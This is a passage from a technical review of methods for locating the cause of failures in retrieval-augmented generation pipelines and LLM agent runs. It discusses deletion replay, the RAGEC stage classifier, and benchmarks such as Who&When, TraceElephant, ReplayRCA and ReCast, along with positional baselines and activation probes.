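Mukhopadhyay and colleagues make this calculation themselves and warn against treating the percentage as a second finding. They give more weight to a version that replaces static usefulness with the scores of two retrieval models and finds that 27.2% of documents are bridge documents. Independence predicts nearly the same figure there too, 27.1%, because 72.9% of the documents have low retrieval scores and 37.1% score above 1.4.

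The average effects of deletion raise a more serious doubt about whether a third of the documents were essential, since removing essential documents should usually do harm. After a deletion, answer quality, measured by F1, rose by 0.02 on average and the quality of the next search rose by 0.05, though the agent needed 0.13 more turns. The average causal score was 1.391, slightly below the value for no effect. Helpful and harmful documents could cancel out in these averages, but so could random changes in both directions.

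Random changes would also explain the correlation, because a causal score that was mostly noise would be unrelated to static usefulness or anything else. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe no placebo replay that could rule this out. They argue that temperature 0 and identical hardware remove most of the variation, and that averages over so many observations should be reliable. But a large sample does not correct the share of documents above a cut-off. If random changes push many scores above 1.4 and as many below it, that share stays high however many documents they test.

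Temperature 0 does not prevent such changes, because deleting even an irrelevant document alters the prompt. That can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and so change the next search. One useful control would be to replay each run from the same step without deleting anything, which measures how much the system varies on its own. Another would be to add an irrelevant passage to the search results and then delete it, which measures the effect of changing the prompt. If about 37% of these placebo deletions also scored above 1.4, the count of bridge documents would not be evidence that the documents mattered.

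The researchers also looked at which names the agent carried into its next search. Names more common in the relevant documents than in the others appeared in that search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. This fits the explanation that documents help by supplying search terms. But the procedure does not exclude names already in the question, which are likely to occur in both the relevant documents and the agent's queries. A direct test would delete the document, check whether the name disappears from the next query, and compare the result with a placebo.

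## Naming the stage or step that caused a failure

Replay measures the effect of changing one step, but a developer with hundreds of failures usually wants to know simply which stage or step to fix. Several systems now identify one automatically. However, a change at any of several places would often have prevented the failure, so which one a system names also depends on its rule for choosing among them.

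### Blaming a stage of a RAG pipeline

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, introduce RAGEC, which assigns each wrong answer to one of four stages: retrieval, reranking, generation, or the earlier chunking stage, which cuts documents into passages. A language model first compares the answer with a reference answer. If the answer is wrong, RAGEC works backward from the output:

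1. Check what share of the passages needed for the answer reached the generator. If the share is high enough, blame generation.
2. Otherwise, check whether the reranker dropped needed passages that the retriever had found. If so, blame reranking.
3. Otherwise, list the key concepts in the question and ask a language model whether the needed passages mention them. If some are missing, blame chunking.
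4. If none of these checks finds a fault, blame retrieval.

If the needed text reached the generator, every earlier stage must have passed it on, so the first check can rule out three stages at once. Leung and colleagues chose this design because it agreed with human annotators better than the others they tried. The method works only on test questions for which someone has recorded the correct answer and the passages that contain it.

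The team labelled 377 wrong answers by hand with the earliest stage that had gone wrong, and RAGEC's output matched 57.8% of these labels. Always answering "retrieval", the most common label, would have matched 42.7%. The largest group of disagreements is 40 answers that the annotators attributed to retrieval and RAGEC attributed to generation. This mistake is likely because RAGEC works backward. If the retriever finds most of the needed passages but misses one, the first check can pass, and RAGEC then never examines the retriever.

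RAGEC also sorts errors into 16 finer types, such as "missed retrieval" or "misinterpretation", and its choice of type matched the annotators' 40.3% of the time. The language model that chooses the type assigned the same type in all ten attempts for 388 of 832 wrong answers, so its consistency doesn't reliably indicate its accuracy.

Leung and colleagues then used the labels to decide what to change. They split documents at sentence boundaries instead of at fixed lengths, retrieved more passages, and passed more of them to the generator.

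| Stage blamed by RAGEC | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 88 |
| Retrieval | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 |
| Generation | 272 | 288 |
| Total | 832 | 534 |

The lower total is good evidence that the labels helped identify useful repairs. The shift towards generation is harder to interpret, because passing on more passages raises the share that reaches the generator. The first check therefore attributes more failures to generation, even for answers whose original fault lay elsewhere.

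### Why the order of repairs changes the blame

Another way to find the stage that caused a failure is to replace a stage with a perfect one and see whether the answer becomes correct. An analyst can simulate a perfect retriever by putting the reference passages into the prompt, and a perfect generator by having an expert answer from the passages the retriever found. The result can depend on which stage the analyst replaces first.

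Suppose a system with a retriever and a generator answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the 40 failures, 12 have only a retrieval fault, 14 have only a generation fault, and 14 have both. Fixing only the retriever would raise the score to 72, fixing only the generator would raise it to 74, and fixing both would raise it to 100.

| Order of replacement | Failures blamed on retrieval | Failures blamed on generation |
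|---|---|---|
| Retriever first | 12 | 28 |
| Generator first | 26 | 14 |
| Average of both orders (Shapley values) | 19 | 21 |

The stage that the analyst replaces second looks like the main problem, whether it is the retriever or the generator. This happens because 14 of the failures have faults in both stages, and their answers become correct only after the second replacement.

The opposite happens when either repair would be enough. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, a user asks why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer says "the country" without naming the Philippines, so the retriever gave it a low score. Keeping the passage together with the sentence that names the country would probably have solved the problem, and so would a retriever that could link "the country" to the Philippines. The analyst will therefore attribute the whole failure to whichever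 stage they repair first.

RAGEC would assign the 14 failures with two faults to retrieval, because the needed text never reached the generator. It would therefore report 26 retrieval errors and 14 generation errors. A team that could improve only one stage might choose the retriever, although a perfect retriever would fix only 12 answers and a perfect generator would fix 14. Measuring the effect of each replacement on the current system is a better basis for that choice. Shapley values are more useful for dividing the total among stages that the team intends to repair together.

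### Who&When and its successors

An agent's run does not pass through a fixed list of stages, so the label has to point to a step. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains records of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Human annotators named the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive mistake, and a method has to reproduce both labels. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, and developers designed the teams by hand for the other 58, which are several times longer.

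In the original tests, a language model judge read the whole record at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly halved the part of the record it was searching. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the best accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure was about 25% on the algorithm-generated runs and 9% on the hand-crafted ones.

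Newer judges do better. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven of them on the 126 algorithm-generated runs. GPT-5.5 named the labelled step most often, in 45.2% of runs, compared with 21.1% for the best method without a language model and 11.9% for a random choice. GPT-5.5's lead over the next three judges was too small to establish a winner. The judges saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, which may explain some of the misses.

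In a separate test with a fixed setup, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% over repeated runs, so even these later models missed about half of the labelled steps. Zhao and colleagues left out the hand-crafted runs because those runs differ in format and typical length, so the scores here should not be averaged with or directly compared to results on them.

The scores may be low partly because Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark that also records each agent's inputs, instructions and tools. It has 220 failures from two teams of agents and a single coding agent.

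A judge that could search these full records named the labelled step in 30.3% of failures and the responsible component in 65.9%. When it was given only the agents' outputs, the figures fell to 17% and 54%. Letting the judge rerun the system from suspicious steps raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. In these tests, the judge was also given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, step accuracy was 26.1% from the records alone and 27.6% with reruns.

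### Three definitions of the decisive step

Some of the disagreement between judges and labels comes from the definition of a decisive step. Suppose a team of agents writes a report about a bridge:

- At step 2, a researcher searches for the year the bridge opened.
- At step 3, the researcher copies the year incorrectly.
- At step 5, a verifier whose job is to check the facts approves the draft.
- At step 8, the system emails the report to the customer.

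| Definition of the decisive step | Step in the example |
|---|---|
| Earliest error that led to the failure | 3 |
| Earliest step after which success is impossible | 8 |
| Earliest step whose replacement repairs the run | 3, or possibly 2 |

Annotators who look for the earliest error choose step 3. This choice is natural for a developer who wants to improve the researcher, but it ignores that the verifier had a chance to catch the mistake.

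TraceElephant uses the second definition. If T₁…ₜ is the record up to step t, the decisive step is

t* = the smallest t for which every feasible continuation of T₁…ₜ fails.

Nobody can test every continuation, so expert annotators estimate this point. Chen and colleagues also consider each component's role. If a verifier should have caught an earlier mistake and did not, they blame the verifier, which is step 5 in the example. This is stricter on the verifier than the formula, because another agent could still have noticed the wrong year before step 8. When the annotators worked independently, their agreement was 0.64 on the step and 0.72 on the responsible component, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They settled the uncertain cases together.

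*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the third definition formally. A step is a "decisive error" if replacing its action with a corrective one and rerunning everything after it would make the run succeed. The earliest such step is the root cause.

This definition can identify a step as the cause even when nothing went wrong there. In the example, a different search at step 2 might have found a page with the year in large print, which the researcher might then have copied correctly, but the original search was reasonable. Unless "corrective" means that the original action was a mistake, the earliest step where a change repairs the outcome can often be the first one. A single successful rerun may also be the result of luck.

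Many runs contain several errors. In TRAIL, a set of 143 agent records with human annotations, 81.1% have more than one marked error, and the average is about four. Any benchmark that accepts only one step per run therefore needs a rule for which error counts as the correct answer.

### Guessing by position

A method can score well without reading the run if the labelled steps tend to be in the same place. Naagarajan and Streif tested this on τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from airline or retail customers by reading and changing a database. A run succeeds if the database ends in the correct state.

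The labels were set by replay, which searched each failed run for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state. Often there was no such change, because the agent had given up or handed the customer to a human. The label then marks the point at which the agent gave up, which is usually the last step.

| Runs | Always name the last step | Best learned method |
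|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, retail | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, airline | 67% | 31% |
| Gemma 2 27B, airline | 41% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, airline | 15% | 32% |

The often-quoted range of 67% to 96% covers the three sets of Llama runs. Canale and Soulis later describe it too broadly, as a result about existing benchmarks in general. On Who&When, the best simple rules of this kind get 16% on the algorithm-generated runs, by always naming the first step, and 12% on the hand-crafted ones, by always naming the last. Also, 14 of the 34 failed Llama 8B airline runs on τ-bench had only one step, so no method could name the wrong one.

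In a separate, larger collection of runs, Naagarajan and Streif measured how often replay could confirm a decisive step. After each step, they checked whether the remaining correct actions could still bring the database to the right state. A step made this impossible in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In the other 530, success remained possible until the agent stopped, so the second definition does not identify any step.

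The share varies widely between tasks. In that collection, it was 36.4% for airline runs and 2.3% for retail runs, while in a newer version of the benchmark it was 87.4% for telecom runs. In a test on coding tasks, the share depended on what counted as recoverable. It was 7.6% if the reference fix had to make the software pass its tests, and 52.4% if the fix only had to apply without conflict.

This replay test measures what a perfect agent could still achieve. The original agent might have lost any realistic chance of recovering long before that point, so the result does not contradict the point of no return that Shen and colleagues estimate from an agent's own continuations.

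When Naagarajan and Streif scored only failures with a confirmed decisive step, the best positional rule was right 44.2% of the time, against 42.5% for a random choice. This supports their claim that the rule's success comes from the labelling convention. But the test covered only 38 failures, and the high score for random choices shows that many of the runs were very short.

Their experiments also show how much the definition of the step to name can affect a judge's score. GPT-4o tended to name an early mistake, while most of the labels marked the point of giving up. When the researchers explained this convention to another judge, Mistral Small 24B, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the Llama 8B airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the 70B ones. Much of its original error therefore came from looking for a different step than the labels marked. Even with the explanation, it did no better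 than always naming the last step.

### Correcting for position

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting how much a method gains over the best positional rule. The correction needs only the labels and the length of each run:

1. Score three rules that always name the first, middle or last step, along with a random choice.
2. Split the runs in two at random, find which of the three rules does best on one part, and measure its accuracy on the other. Repeat this with many random splits and average the results, so that the rule gets no advantage from being selected on the data that tests it.
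3. Subtract the rule's accuracy from the method's accuracy to get the "positional lift", and report its uncertainty.
4. If several methods or benchmarks appear together, correct for the number of comparisons.

The next table applies this idea to Who&When, using each rule's accuracy on the full set of runs. RAFFLES and CHIEF are two published attribution systems. The lift for GPT-5.5 combines Zhao and colleagues' score with Naagarajan and Streif's rule.

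| Runs and method | Accuracy | Best positional rule | Lift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-generated, RAFFLES | 51.6% | 15.9% | +36 |
| Algorithm-generated, GPT-5.5 in CatchBench | 45.2% | 15.9% | +29 |
| Algorithm-generated, best original result | 25.4% | 15.9% | +10 |
| Hand-crafted, CHIEF | 29.3% | 12.1% | +17 |
| Hand-crafted, RAFFLES | 27.6% | 12.1% | +16 |
| Hand-crafted, best original result | 8.6% | 12.1% | −3 |

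RAFFLES and CHIEF reliably beat the positional rule, but the original methods do not. The comparison also depends on which rule is used. Always naming the second step is right in 26.0% of the algorithm-generated runs, slightly more often than the best original method, though GPT-5.5 and RAFFLES do much better.

A positive lift shows that a method used more than the positions covered by the rules. A method with a lift of zero or less may still have read the run carefully but looked for a different kind of step. To check that the correction can detect real skill, Naagarajan and Streif had two language models find the first wrong step in mathematical solutions, where position gives little help. The models' lifts ranged from 9 to 33 points.

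### Scoring repairs instead of labels

Canale and Soulis avoid labels by testing whether a diagnosis leads to a successful repair. In the after-the-fact track of ReplayRCA, a model reads the full record of a failed run in their simulated shop. It is told that the run failed but not why, and it must choose one step and a replacement action for it. The original agent then continues the run alone. The software removes or shortens free text in the replacement action so the model cannot use it to send the agent instructions. The score, called causal repair, is the success rate after the repair minus the success rate of the placebo replay described earlier.

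The researchers kept only stable failures, where the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the same task and at most one of five restarts succeeded without a repair. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each.

Of the 13 models tested, Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval +40 to +63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest at +32.3. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 78 pairs of models differed reliably. The models may still differ, because 62 failures are too few to detect moderate differences. The researchers estimate that distinguishing two models 10 points apart would take about 84 failures.

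Small changes in the setup could also reorder the models. With a larger reasoning budget, Claude Haiku 5.5 rose to +47.4, which would have placed it fourth. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of space on seven failures and scored zero on each. Counting only its valid answers would have raised its score from +47.1 to +53.1, the highest of any model.

GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from +45.2 to +28.1 when it had to repair the last step every time. This is a substantial loss, but the model kept more than half of its score. It still read the run and chose the replacement action, so this is a milder test than using a rule that ignores the run's content.

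Canale and Soulis then compared these scores with a label-based ranking. They labeled each failure with the step that the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra matched this label on 87% of failures and would have ranked first, although it ranked eighth in causal repair. Agreement with other judges is therefore an imperfect substitute for finding a repair that works.

### Why a repair point need not be the cause

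A repair can work at a step other than the one where the failure began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the company's refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy at step 5 or issuing the correct refund at step 40 could repair the run. ReplayRCA accepts both answers, while a benchmark that requires the original cause would accept only one.

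A repair can succeed even when it replaces a harmless action. Suppose the agent refunds €10 too little at step 20 and looks up an unrelated order at step 30. Replacing the lookup with a further €10 refund makes the final total correct. The placebo does not show that the lookup was harmless, because it measures only whether the replacement helped.

In 33 of the 62 failures, some of the information was in images, and in 17 of these the agent never opened an image. A model could repair such a run by opening one at any of several steps, even though there may be no single recorded action that was wrong. These 17 failures were also easier to repair, with an average score of +50.2 points, compared with +27.6 when the agent had looked at the images.

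Conversely, if two independent mistakes each spoil the outcome, a correct diagnosis of the first will score zero unless the agent happens to avoid the second when it continues. Five of the 62 failures remained after every model's attempted repair, and Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several mistakes in this way.

The repair score is more useful for an operator who wants to rescue failed runs. A developer who wants to stop the agent from skipping the policy in future also needs to know about step 5, even if a repair at step 40 works more often.

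### Reading a judge's internal states

In 2026, researchers also began using the activations of a model that reads the record to look for the decisive step. This model is a judge, not the agent that failed, so its activations can show how the judge represents the failure but not what happened inside the agent.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested seven small open models on Who&When. They took each model's activation at the end of every step and trained a probe to separate labelled steps from the others. On a new run, the probe scores every step and picks the one with the highest score.

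| Step accuracy across the seven models | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt for each model | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |

Grafting is meant to make the model itself give the better answer. It first selects one group of attention heads that usually attend most to the labelled step, then a second group that strongly influences which step number the model writes. When the model reads a new run, the first group votes on a step, and grafting adds a signal for that step to the second group. The method needs labels to select the heads, but not for the new run.

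Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information about the failing step than their answers show. The results are consistent with this, but the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled runs of the same benchmark, while the prompted model was given no examples. The probe may have learned which step positions are usually labelled as the failure. Zheng and colleagues report no positional baseline, and always naming the second step would be correct for about 26% of the algorithm-generated runs.

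Larger models with ordinary prompts did better than the small models with probes. GPT-5.6 Terra named the labelled step in 52.4% of the algorithm-generated runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39.3% of the hand-crafted ones. All the percentages in the study are consistent with test sets of 63 algorithm-generated and 28 hand-crafted runs, about half of each collection, so they are not directly comparable with scores on the full collections. One more correct answer on the 28 hand-crafted runs would add 3.6 percentage points.

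Jin and colleagues' method, ReCast, uses a larger judge and more training data. A 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5, processes the run. ReCast averages the model's activations in selected layers over each step and measures how far each step differs from the average step in successful runs. A smaller network then processes all the steps together and ranks them. For Who&When and TraceElephant, the researchers trained this network on a separate collection of 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs. For the other two benchmarks, they trained it on part of the same benchmark.

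| Benchmark | Random step | GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 16% | 32% | 45% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 6% | 19% | 33% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 13% | 29% | 36% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 6% | 16% | 27% |
| AFTraj-2K | 11% | 54% | 84% |
| Who&When Pro | 26% | 64% | 91% |

ReCast scored 84% and 91% on the two benchmarks it was trained on. These scores show that it can learn a benchmark's labels, but they are weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar agent, for which 27% to 45% is a better guide. The same prompted judge also scored twice as high on Who&When Pro as on the algorithm-generated part of Who&When, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark it came from.

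ReCast's advantage over prompting depends on the judge. In CatchBench, GPT-5.5 with a single prompt did about as well as ReCast on the algorithm-generated runs. ReCast may still be useful when its features are already available, because it can then rank the steps without a language model writing an analysis.

Activations may be better for detecting that a run failed than for locating the failure. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far the agent's activations at each step lay from those in successful runs. This distance separated failed from successful runs with an area under the ROC curve of 0.79, compared with 0.64 for transcript length. But the most unusual step matched the labelled step in only 12% to 53% of the Llama runs, far less often than the last step did. Since most of the labels mark where the agent gave up, this is weak evidence about whether activations can locate a mistake.

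Jin and colleagues compare ReCast with always naming the first step and with choosing at random. They don't compare it with always naming the middle or last step, or with a rule learned from the training labels. A simple control for both studies would be to train the same kind of classifier on only each step's position and the length of the run. If that classifier did nearly as well, the activations would have added little.
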